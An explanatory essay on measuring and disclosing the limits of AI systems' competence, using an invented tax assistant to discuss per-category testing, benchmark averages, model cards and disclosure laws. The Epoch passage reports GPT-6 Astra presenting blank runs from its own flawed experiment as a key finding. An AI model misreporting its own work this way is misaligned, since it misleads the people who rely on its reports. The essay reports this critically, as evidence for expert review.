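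Another difficulty is that a model's success on one task doesn't assure success on others that look similar. People who saw a model solve a puzzle about Claire expected it to solve a similar one about Alice, but it failed.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an artificial task that shows how this can happen. A neural network reads a board of records and has to predict what kind of board will come next. The right prediction depends on both a total calculated from the current board and a setting carried over from earlier boards. Two identical boards can therefore need different predictions, though they would look like the same problem to someone who saw only those boards. The network learned to calculate some totals better than others, which partly explained why its predictions were uneven. With a large commercial model, researchers rarely know what intermediate steps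 a task requires, so they have little basis for saying which tasks are similar.

Map-makers use machine learning to fill in places that nobody has visited. A model that uses climate and satellite data to estimate how much plant matter a forest contains can fail in a forest close to a training site, if that forest's conditions are unlike any in the training data. *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020) proposes measuring how much a place's conditions differ from the most similar training data, instead of how far away the place is. Conditions that matter more to the model get more weight. Places where the difference is within a set limit form the *area of applicability*, where the model's average error should match the error measured in testing.

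Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, argue that map-makers should restrict both their predictions and their accuracy figures to the model's area of applicability. They simulated forest maps of part of the Amazon basin, where they could compare every prediction with a known value. When a model had to predict for a new region, all three ways of testing it on held-back training data overestimated its accuracy. Within the area of applicability, the estimates were closer to its true accuracy. The paper is the best published precedent for stating where an accuracy figure does not apply.

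Predicting whether a chatbot can answer a question requires a way to measure the question's difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a question requires, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge. A language model graded 16,108 test questions on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. By running an AI system on these questions, the researchers could estimate its ability on the same scales. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2.

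According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the version later published in *Nature*, the method predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, both now old. That accuracy should be compared with how often the models succeed. If a model solved 80% of the questions, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time but would never warn anyone of a failure. Zhou and colleagues report that their scales beat other prediction methods, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task, so the approach is promising. It also shows that a broad label such as "reasoning" conveys little, since the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

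A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question, or when the supplier adds a tool such as a search engine or a calculator. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish the model from the whole system that people use, and suggest comparing the model's test results with the strengths and weaknesses its users encounter. A supplier who tests a tax assistant with carefully written prompts learns what an expert can get from it, but a junior accountant typing in a hurry may get worse results.

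### Declaring a use and marking what is untested

A supplier can avoid much of this problem by making a narrower claim. It can list 12 kinds of tax question, even though it can't list everything a language model might do, and "9 of 12 tested" then has a clear meaning. If that list doesn't suit the accounting firm, the firm can write its own. ISO already allows this for maps. Users who need more information than the producer supplies can treat their own requirements as the specification and follow the producer's testing procedure.

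The claim should also give the test date and apply only to the version and setup that the supplier tested, including the tools and any standing instructions. If the supplier changes the version or setup, it should repeat the test, because the old figures describe a different product.

That leaves the kinds of question nobody has tested. Chart-makers mark water that nobody has surveyed, so that a sailor does not take an empty patch for a safe one. An AI disclosure should follow the same rule, because a reader who finds warnings about foreign pensions and none about partnership income may assume that partnership income is fine. The supplier might write:

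> The system correctly answered 78 of 80 questions about domestic income tax and 12 of 20 about foreign pensions. It has not been tested on partnership income. Any kind of question not listed here counts as untested.

The last sentence is necessary because a disclosure can't list everything that nobody has tested. The disclosure should also distinguish "untested" from "unreliable". The assistant may be excellent on partnership income, and a firm that needs it for that work could pay for a test.

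How much an untested area matters depends on how often users enter it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters, the longer ones being dangerous. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span she is on averages 6.8 meters over the walk. Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but she would still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones.

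Similarly, "9 of 12 tested" can overstate coverage, because the three untested kinds of question might make up half of what the firm's staff ask. The supplier should therefore give each category's share of real questions, if it knows it. Linnenbrink and colleagues make the related point that only a random sample from a map's whole area of use gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. For the assistant, the equivalent is a random sample of the questions staff actually ask.

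One objection to this approach, which Morris and colleagues concede, is that detailed profiles may confuse the people they are meant to help. Another, from the design studio Projects by IF, is that showing users how competent a system is can create false certainty and shift responsibility onto them. A narrow scope makes this shift easy, since a supplier could declare only 12 kinds of question, sell the assistant for everything, and blame an accountant for asking any other kind. The declared scope should therefore cover everything the supplier advertises. A supplier that advertises help with "all your tax questions" would have to include all tax questions in the scope and mark most of them untested.

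## Measuring where the system is reliable

Before a supplier can write "78 of 80" in a disclosure, it has to decide which questions to ask, how many of each kind, and how often to repeat them. Most published scores are averages over a fixed set of questions, called a *benchmark*. An average can be accurate for the benchmark and still suggest better performance than users experience.

### What an average hides

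Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, explains how in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered *knowledge points* on the line, the system has the right answer. For a task between two of these points, it draws a straight line from one answer to the other, while the true answer wanders at random between them. The expected squared error at a task x, between the points x_i and x_{i+1}, is

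σ²(x) = (x − x_i)(x_{i+1} − x)/(x_{i+1} − x_i)

The error is zero at both points and largest halfway between them. For a gap of length X, the maximum error is X/4 and the average is X/6.

Each span of the bridge in the previous section can represent a gap between knowledge points. The spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters, so they average 5 meters, but the average a walker experiences is 6.8 meters because it weights each span by its length. A benchmark that counts every gap once would report an average error of 5/6, or 0.83, while users whose tasks are spread evenly along the line would see an average error of 6.8/6, or 1.13.

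That difference can decide whether the system is worth using. Gans sets the value of using the system for a task at 1 − σ²(x)/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error, and the value of not using it at zero. With q = 1, the benchmark figure implies a gain of 0.17 per task, but the real result is a loss of 0.13, so a user who can't see the gaps is better off not using the system.

A user who can see the gaps should use the system for every task in the short gaps and for tasks within about 1.2 meters of either end of the long ones. These make up 43% of all tasks, and if she does the rest without the system, her average gain over all tasks is 0.24. The system is the same whether or not she can see the gaps, so the whole improvement comes from knowing where it is reliable.

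Gans treats a larger model as one with more knowledge points. Doubling the points shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 meters and halves the errors. The user with q = 1 can then rely on the system for everything. But a user with half her tolerance for error, q = 0.5, would lose 0.13 per task by using it blindly, the same as the first user lost with the smaller model. If people give better models work where mistakes do more harm, they may find them no more reliable than the old ones.

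The result depends heavily on the assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. A walker who spent 80% of her time on the short spans would experience an average span of 3.2 meters, less than the plain average of 5 meters. Real systems may often be like this, because developers probably have the most data on the tasks people ask about most. The assumption that the benchmark counts each gap once matters just as much, since a random sample of users' real tasks would not have this bias. The assumptions that the truth wanders and that tasks lie on a single line matter less. The exact formula depends on them, but Gans notes that users would still be overexposed to large gaps if tasks varied in many dimensions.

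The model also assumes that developers add points at random. A developer who aimed at the worst gap could do much better. On a bridge with one span of each length, adding a point in the middle of the 8-meter span would cut the error users experience from 1.13 to 0.60, while adding it in the middle of the 2-meter span would cut the error only to 1.10. A benchmark that counts each gap once would show the same improvement for either point, so it gives the developer no reason to choose the more useful one.

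Knowledge points are a modeling device, and nobody can count them in a real chatbot. A tester has to use the system's answers to estimate where the gaps are.

### Splitting the test by task

Developers can start by reporting results separately for each kind of task, with the number of questions and an interval showing which true rates would fit the result. The invented tax assistant answered 78 of 80 questions on domestic income tax correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 91% to 99%. It answered 12 of 20 questions on foreign pensions correctly, which gives an interval of 39% to 78%. A firm that wants at least 95% of answers to be right can rule out using the assistant for pensions, but it can't yet tell whether the assistant is accurate enough for domestic tax, because that interval includes rates above and below 95%.

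An assistant that answers every test question correctly may still make errors later. If it were wrong 5% of the time, it would have a 4.6% chance of answering 60 questions in a row correctly. A tester who finds no errors in 60 questions can therefore be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 5%. The table shows how many questions it takes to establish various limits with 95% confidence.

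| Errors found | To show fewer than 10% are wrong | To show fewer than 5% are wrong | To show fewer than 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 questions | 59 questions | 299 questions |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

With two errors, the supplier would have needed 124 questions on domestic tax instead of 80. Testing 12 kinds of question to the 5% standard takes at least 708 questions, and more if the assistant makes any mistakes. If each question takes ten minutes to write and mark, an accountant would need about three weeks. There is also a 46% chance, if the tests are independent, that at least one of the twelve 95% intervals will miss the true rate, so the supplier should repeat the test for any category with a surprising result.

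Splitting an overall score by type of task can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A company that chose a coding tool by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

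The average for a category can also conceal large errors. In the artificial prediction task of *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, the networks' average error was tiny, but on sequences the researcher designed to be difficult, some predictions were as wrong as if the network had remembered the setting from earlier boards the wrong way round. The networks also tended to misread boards with totals close to a cutoff between two categories. Tax law has many cutoffs, so a tester should include incomes just above and just below each one and report those results separately, because a test with many borderline cases would make the assistant look worse on ordinary questions than it is.

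If the categories are too broad, the errors that users report will cluster in one part of a category, such as pensions from a single country. The system may also score much lower on a random sample of real questions than it did on the test. Either result is a reason to divide the category further.

### Repeating and rewording questions

A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured both effects in 18 models. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variations that should be equally difficult. The researchers asked each model every question six times.

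They then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four runs each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of n, the chance that k runs drawn from those n are all correct is

C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose a model gets three questions right on all six runs and the fourth right on five. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%. But of the 15 ways to choose four runs of the last question, only 5 avoid the failure, so the model scores 33% on the group.

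The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which requires all 16 answers in a group to be correct, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Gaps between models were also wider on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on groups of 16. Kelly and colleagues point out that some of this widening follows from how the measure is calculated, since one wrong answer fails the whole group.

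Which figure to disclose depends on the use. The single-answer rate applies to an accountant who asks a question once. The stricter rate is more relevant to a firm that builds the assistant into an automatic process where every step has to succeed. The stricter rate is meaningless without the number of runs and wordings, because almost any system will look inconsistent if the tester repeats the question often enough.

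On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. A user might catch the occasional errors by asking again, but she won't catch the consistent ones that way, so the supplier needs to tell her about them.

How a model does on one wording of a question is a poor guide to how it does on others. Among the 12 best models, most groups of four questions with any failures had them on only one question. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 runs, but got the other three wrong only 11 times in total. A tester who left out that variation would have concluded that the models had little trouble with the puzzle. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that an older test,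 ReliabilityBench, presents each question in 27 ways.

Kelly and colleagues also found that the types of question people find easiest tend to be the hardest for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and well on counting objects, which the models often got wrong. Testers who concentrate on questions that seem hard to them may therefore miss where the models fail.

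Six runs of 544 questions make 3,264 answers per model, too many to mark by hand, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark them. They then used another model to check the answers it had marked wrong, and about 3% looked defensible. They did not run the same check on answers marked right, so Gemini may also have marked some wrong answers right. If the supplier asks its 20 pension questions six times each, it gets 120 answers to only 20 different questions, so the interval for pensions should remain wide. The researchers calculated their own intervals by treating each group of four as a unit.

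The test includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how models do in everyday use. It also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody gave human testers the variations, and their score on the strict measure is unknown. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, each trying a question once. If their mistakes were independent, a person would get four such questions right in a row only about 68% of the time.

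### Predicting success from a task's demands

A supplier can't test a system on every question in advance, but it may be able to predict how the system will do on a new one. The ADeLe (annotated demand levels) method rates what each question requires on 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues use these ratings, along with a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, to build an *assessor*, a separate model that predicts whether a given AI system will succeed on a new question.

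Suppose the tax assistant correctly answers 57 of 60 questions rated 3 for the specialist knowledge they require, and 12 of 24 rated 4. Nobody has tested it on partnership income. If most partnership questions rate a 4, the supplier has reason to expect frequent errors there and should test that category first. It should still mark the category "untested" in the disclosure, perhaps with the prediction beside it.

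Once the scales exist, the method takes little human work because a language model rates the questions, but it does need a few hundred answers that someone has already marked. A question's ratings stay the same when the system changes, so the supplier only has to run the new version on the old questions and estimate its abilities again.

ADeLe's weakness is that a model can succeed on one question and fail another that makes the same demands. The soccer puzzles about Claire and Alice would have almost identical ratings, yet Llama-2 solved one and failed the other. The variations in *Humanity's First Exam* were meant to be equally hard, but the models' failures still tended to be concentrated on one question in a group. ADeLe's question bank, which covers 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), also consists entirely of text. Kelly and colleagues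 found that about three-quarters of the wrong answers they recorded were errors in reading images, which text questions offer little help in predicting.

The supplier can check an assessor by comparing its predictions with the system's results on new questions. The predictions should be well calibrated and should also discriminate, giving a low chance of success for many of the questions the system gets wrong.

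*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends this line of work from what a system can do to what it tends to do (its *propensities*). A disclosure needs to cover both, because an assistant may be able to decline questions on inheritance tax but still usually answer them.

### Measuring distance from tested questions

In Gans's model, error grows with distance from the nearest knowledge points, and he suggests that evaluators report performance by distance from the training data. Map-makers already have a way to measure that distance. Meyer and Pebesma, who proposed the area of applicability for mapping models, calculate a *dissimilarity index*:

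DI = d/d̄

Here d is the distance from a new place to the most similar training site, and d̄ is the average distance between training sites. Both distances measure differences in conditions such as temperature and rainfall. Meyer and Pebesma express each condition in standard deviations and then weight it by importance.

Suppose temperature has a weight of 3 and rainfall a weight of 1. A forest differs from its most similar training site by 0.4 standard deviations in temperature and 0.5 in rainfall. The weighted differences are 1.2 and 0.5, so d = √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3. If the training sites are 2.6 apart on average, the index is 0.5.

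To decide whether 0.5 is too far, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for the training sites. They compare each site with the most similar site from a different group in the accuracy test. The largest value, excluding outliers, becomes the limit. If the limit were 0.4, this forest would lie outside the area of applicability.

Chemists have a similar concept, the *applicability domain*, for models that predict properties such as toxicity from a compound's structure. In 2004, the OECD made a defined domain one of its five principles for validating such models. A chemist can set aside predictions for compounds that fall below a chosen similarity to every compound in the training data. One common measure of similarity divides the number of structural features two molecules share by the number that at least one of them has. Two molecules with ten features each, eight of them shared, have 12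 distinct features between them and a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67.

A chatbot's training data are usually secret and too varied to be much use, but a supplier can measure how far a user's question is from the questions it has tested. Software can turn each question into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a question is far from every tested question, the product could label it untested. This takes very little computation per question and works on topics the supplier never thought to list.

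The distance measure can't show that a question close to the tested ones is safe. A mapping model's weights reflect what matters to its predictions, whereas an embedding reflects general similarity of meaning. "Can my client deduct this?" and "Can my client's employer deduct this?" are close in wording but may have opposite answers. If the system errs as often on new questions close to the tested ones as on distant ones, the distance measure is not tracking reliability and the supplier should drop it.

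### Grading real work by hand

All of these methods work best with short questions that have definite answers. Much professional work instead produces a letter, a chart or a plan, and someone has to judge whether it is good enough. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* tests how well AI does tasks that people do regularly. In Epoch's first attempt, by one of its researchers in February 2026, AI failed every task.

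In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design and short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results against the same requirements they would use for a human employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

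In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check might confirm that the experiment ran and that the report contained findings, but it took someone who understood the experiment to see that the main finding was wrong.

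On November 17, Epoch published results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard, not even the two that top its benchmark index.

Samples are small because the people who normally do the work have to grade the results by hand, which takes time. A system that fails all 11 tasks might still succeed on up to 24% of similar ones, by the same arithmetic as before, if the tasks were a random sample. Epoch's average also leaves out some successes. Its staff removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A supplier that drops solved tasks should say so, or readers will underestimate the system's usefulness.

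An accounting firm could run a small test of an assistant on 30 finished client files. The assistant would redo each file, and a senior accountant would mark its work and the original human work without knowing which was which. The firm should record how many files she would send out unchanged and how long the others take to fix, because an average score across requirements shows neither. If a second accountant often disagrees with her marks, the standard is too vague to support a published figure. Clients sending back work she had passed would be a sign of the same problem, but would cost the firm more.

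### Leaked questions and changed versions

A system may score well on any of these tests by reproducing answers it could not have worked out, if the questions or close copies of them were in its training data. Hong, Burnham and Bye say that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. Kelly and colleagues guard against this by publishing only 112 of their questions and keeping 432 private. The two sets rank models almost identically, so if a later model does much better on the public questions than its private score would predict, the public questions have probably leaked into its training data. However, outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes.

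To keep test questions out of a system's training data, an accounting firm can write them about its own recent cases and never publish them. It can also ask about tax rules that took effect after training ended, since those questions and their answers can't have been in the training data. But these questions test whether the system can find new rules as well as apply them, so their results belong in a separate category.

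Results also go out of date, sometimes even when the product name stays the same. After Anthropic withdrew and re-released Fable 5, the model scored 54.8% on a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* attributes the drop to a new safety filter that diverted some harmless coding requests to an older model. Scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed. Before Kelly and colleagues could run their final test, Google withdrew one of the models they had used to develop their questions and redirected requests for it to its successor.

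The setup around a model can matter more than the version. OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on a reasoning benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 with particularly powerful tools and 63% with the standard ones, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Epoch AI tested one open model, GLM-4.6, through 15 companies that host it. The Decoder reported that its score on the same science questions ranged from about 80% to under 40%, partly because some hosts cut answers short or passed on the wrong settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam* fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the researchers used a cheaper setting with less reasoning effort.

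These cases undermine another of Gans's assumptions, that an update never makes the system worse at any task. He uses it to show that users can miss improvements. People who have learned to avoid a system for pensions get no new evidence of how well it handles them, so they may go on avoiding it after an update has fixed the problem. The Fable 5 case shows the opposite risk, that people will keep relying on a system for work it no longer does as well. Retesting by category would let the supplier tell users about both kinds of change.

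A quick retest will catch only large changes. A tester needs about 370 questions for each version to have a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 55%, or usually fewer if both versions answer the same questions. With 60 questions per category, a supplier could easily miss a drop as large as Fable 5's. A supplier that updates its product every few weeks may not be able to run a full retest each time. It can instead retest the categories in which errors harm users most, and leave the old version number and date on every other figure.

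## Writing the standing document

A supplier that has tested its system category by category still has to publish the results in a format buyers can use. AI developers, hospitals and carmakers have each come up with their own, and some of these formats are much more precise than others about what a system can't do.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

An electronic component such as a capacitor comes with a datasheet listing the voltages and temperatures it can withstand. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., first circulated in 2018) proposed that people who build machine learning datasets write something similar. It lists questions about why they made the dataset, how they collected the data, and which uses it doesn't suit. Potential users can learn about gaps in the data from the answers, but not how often a model trained on the data is right.

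In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, with headings for intended use, out-of-scope uses, test data, results and caveats. They wanted developers to break down the results by group and by conditions of use. One of their examples, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives separate error rates for older and younger men and women. A card written this way reports local reliability, so it would show an accounting firm that its tax assistant does worse on foreign pensions than on domestic tax. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes later versions that are interactive or machine-readable.

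Laboratories now publish *system cards* for their largest general-purpose models. These can run to more than a hundred pages and cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. Much of the text covers misuse, dangerous abilities and misbehavior. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) credits system cards with making risks to society visible but rates them low on comparability, which someone choosing between two products needs.

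OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025 and now several models old, is more specific than most documents that consumers see. OpenAI ran the model on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and had another model check the answers for mistakes. The check found "at least one major factual error" in 11.6% of answers from the standard version and 4.8% of those from the version that reasons at length. On a consumer help page, Anthropic has warned that Claude "can occasionally produce responses that are incorrect or misleading" and advised users to scrutinize high-stakes advice.

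The system card gives an error rate of 11.6% and explains the test behind it, while "occasionally" in the other document could mean one answer in ten or one in a thousand. But the 11.6% is an average over everything people ask ChatGPT about. An accountant with a question about a foreign pension can't tell from either document whether the model tends to get such questions wrong.

### Labels for hospitals and limits for cars

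In 2020, researchers at Duke University published a one-page "model facts" label for hospital staff who use predictive software. Their example covers a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label lists the model's accuracy and the uses to avoid. One of these is using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because the developers had not trained or evaluated it on patients there. A nurse can follow that warning without knowing statistics, because it depends only on which ward the patient is in.

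The *operational design domain* of an automated driving system is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as types of road, weather, times of day and speeds. When Mercedes-Benz introduced its Drive Pilot system in the United States, it limited the system to heavy daytime traffic on certain freeways in California and Nevada, in clear weather and at no more than 40 miles per hour. Within those limits, the driver could look away from the road. The system alerted the driver to take over when the car was about to go outside them.

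The driver doesn't have to remember the system's limits, because the car can measure its speed and location and refuse to start the system outside those limits. A supplier of a tax assistant could likewise try using software to recognize and block questions about foreign pensions. That would be harder, because software sorts questions by topic less reliably than a car measures its speed. An accountant might, for example, ask about "money from my client's old job in Lisbon" without mentioning a pension.

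An operational design domain also leaves out the failure rate, which the accounting firm would want. It lists the conditions of use, but a buyer has to find out separately how safe the system is within them, such as on a permitted freeway on a clear day.

### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to disclose the limits of an AI system's competence. It applies to *high-risk* systems, which include AI used for hiring, for judging creditworthiness, or as a safety component in regulated products. The supplier must provide instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose and the level of accuracy the supplier has tested and expects. The instructions must also cover any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

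Suppliers do not have to comply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, updated October 21, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time.

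One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that suppliers were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A supplier drafting instructions for use today therefore has no harmonized European standard for measuring or wording its accuracy figures. It could arguably satisfy the accuracy requirement with a single average, such as 90%, but the duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy should make it disclose a weakness like foreign pensions.

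The invented tax assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act. But since August 2025, the Act has required most makers of new general-purpose models to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. The assistant's supplier, which uses another company's model, could ask for that information. The Act also requires these makers to publish a summary of their training data, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a similar law in California. Those summaries cover where the data came from, and a reader can't work out a model's error rate from them.

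The best-known general guidance in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Under item MAP 2.2, an organization documents a system's "knowledge limits" and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help them make decisions. NIST does not prescribe a format or a minimum test. In July 2025 the White House called for a revision of the framework, but the subjects it wanted removed, such as misinformation and climate change, do not include knowledge limits.

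Health care has a binding rule, but it is about to end. Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool have had to make 31 facts about the tool available to its users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the tool's developer, who paid for it, its intended use and its out-of-scope uses, all in plain language. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the requirement to a nutrition label in a February letter about the plan to drop it.

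*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the new rule, HTI-5, removes both this label and the duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The health department had proposed deleting 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and deleted only 14, but it still removed the AI label.

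Makers of many hospital tools will still have a reason to disclose the tools' limits. By law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its maker avoids a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains the conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. According to CITI Program, a provider of research training, the agency recommends stating which patients the software is for, the inputs it needs, the results of clinical validation and the known limitations.

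Software for urgent decisions generally fails this condition, because clinicians don't have time to check its reasoning. The FDA thus recognizes that a written explanation is of little use to someone who must act at once. It is also of little use to the junior accountant with a client on the phone.

The FDA has also drafted guidance on AI that does count as a medical device. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* includes an example model card in an appendix. The agency is still considering what to require of generative AI, and published a discussion paper in August 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

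The US Constitution may limit compulsory warnings. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy that involves disclaimers. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued in its comments that the proposal's disclaimer regime would compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. The group did not oppose all disclosure rules, and suggested other measures that it thought courts were more likely to uphold.

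### How much the documents leave out

Most audits have looked at model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of them. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. More than 80% contained nothing on how to interpret the model's decisions.

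In a much larger audit, published in 2024, Liang and colleagues analyzed about 32,000 cards from the same site. Only about 17% had a completed section on limitations and about 15% had one on evaluation, while roughly three-quarters had one on training. The two audits' figures for limitations appear to conflict, perhaps because they sampled cards differently or because one counted any mention and the other only completed sections. In both audits, a buyer would usually learn more from a card about how developers built the model than about where it fails.

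*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by reviewing earlier work. It also cites evidence that models sometimes perform worse in independent use than their suppliers claim, so a completed card can still mislead. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a study of how 256 cards deal with ethics. The most common themes were risky behavior, intended uses and ways to reduce risk.

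It is unclear whether the large laboratories do better. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities scored companies on how much they disclose about their models, including the models' data, computing power and limits. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had changed the criteria.

None of these audits covers the manuals and contracts that come with commercial products, such as software for accountants. Those documents could be better than the audited ones, since paying customers can ask questions, or worse, since outsiders rarely see them.

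An auditor who counts completed headings can also reward a complete report of an unsound test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to report AI tests and scores how complete each report is. It warns that developers may present a high score as proof that a test was sound, which it calls "safetywashing". For example, a developer can record a suspected leak of test questions in the free text on limitations, but that text doesn't count towards the score. This matters to regulators too, because most regulatory audits of AI systems rely on documents as their main evidence, according to *PASTA* (2026).

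### Whether anyone reads them

One reason the health department gave for repealing the hospital label was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). In its original proposal, quoted by Healthcare Dive (2025), the department also said it had "no publicly available evidence" that the label had improved care, for example by getting rid of faulty or untested algorithms.

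Most public comments opposed the repeal, and some pointed out that clinicians were never the label's main readers. A hospital's procurement, governance and safety staff could use it to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare the tool's results with the supplier's claims.

The commenters make a strong point. Junior accountants, too, can benefit from a document they never open if the firm's partners act on it. Counting how often clinicians open a card doesn't measure this benefit. The department's other point, the lack of evidence, is weak because the rule had been in force for less than a year when the department wrote the proposal, and a hospital that rejected a tool after reading its label would have had little reason to announce it.

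But the commenters had no good evidence either. Nobody seems to have measured how often procurement staff read these documents or how often the documents change what they buy. *MetaGAI* cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues in which interactive model cards helped people understand a model's behavior. That is encouraging about the format, but people in a study have agreed to look at the card, unlike a busy buyer.

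### Judging a statement of limits

A good statement of a limit includes a task, a rate, a test, a date and an action. Readers need the task to recognize when the limit applies, and the rate to decide whether it matters for their purpose. The test and the date let them judge how much to trust the rate, and the action is what they should do differently. If the supplier has not tested the task, "untested" should replace the rate.

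The table applies these five checks to the examples above.

| Statement | Task | Rate | Test | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's help page | None | "Occasionally" | None | None | Scrutinize high-stakes advice |
| GPT-5 system card | All ChatGPT conversations together | 11.6% or 4.8% of answers | Realistic prompts, marked by a model | August 2025 | None tied to the rate |
| Duke's sepsis label, on intensive care | Patients in intensive care | Untested | None yet | On the label | Do not use there without further evaluation |
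| Drive Pilot's design domain | Named roads, weather and speeds | None | None | None | Driver takes over |

The sepsis warning works best, even though it has no numbers, because it describes a situation the reader can recognize and explains what to do. The system card has the best evidence but is the least helpful for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

Suppose the supplier of the tax assistant has written this:

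> The assistant may be less accurate on complex international matters. Please verify important information.

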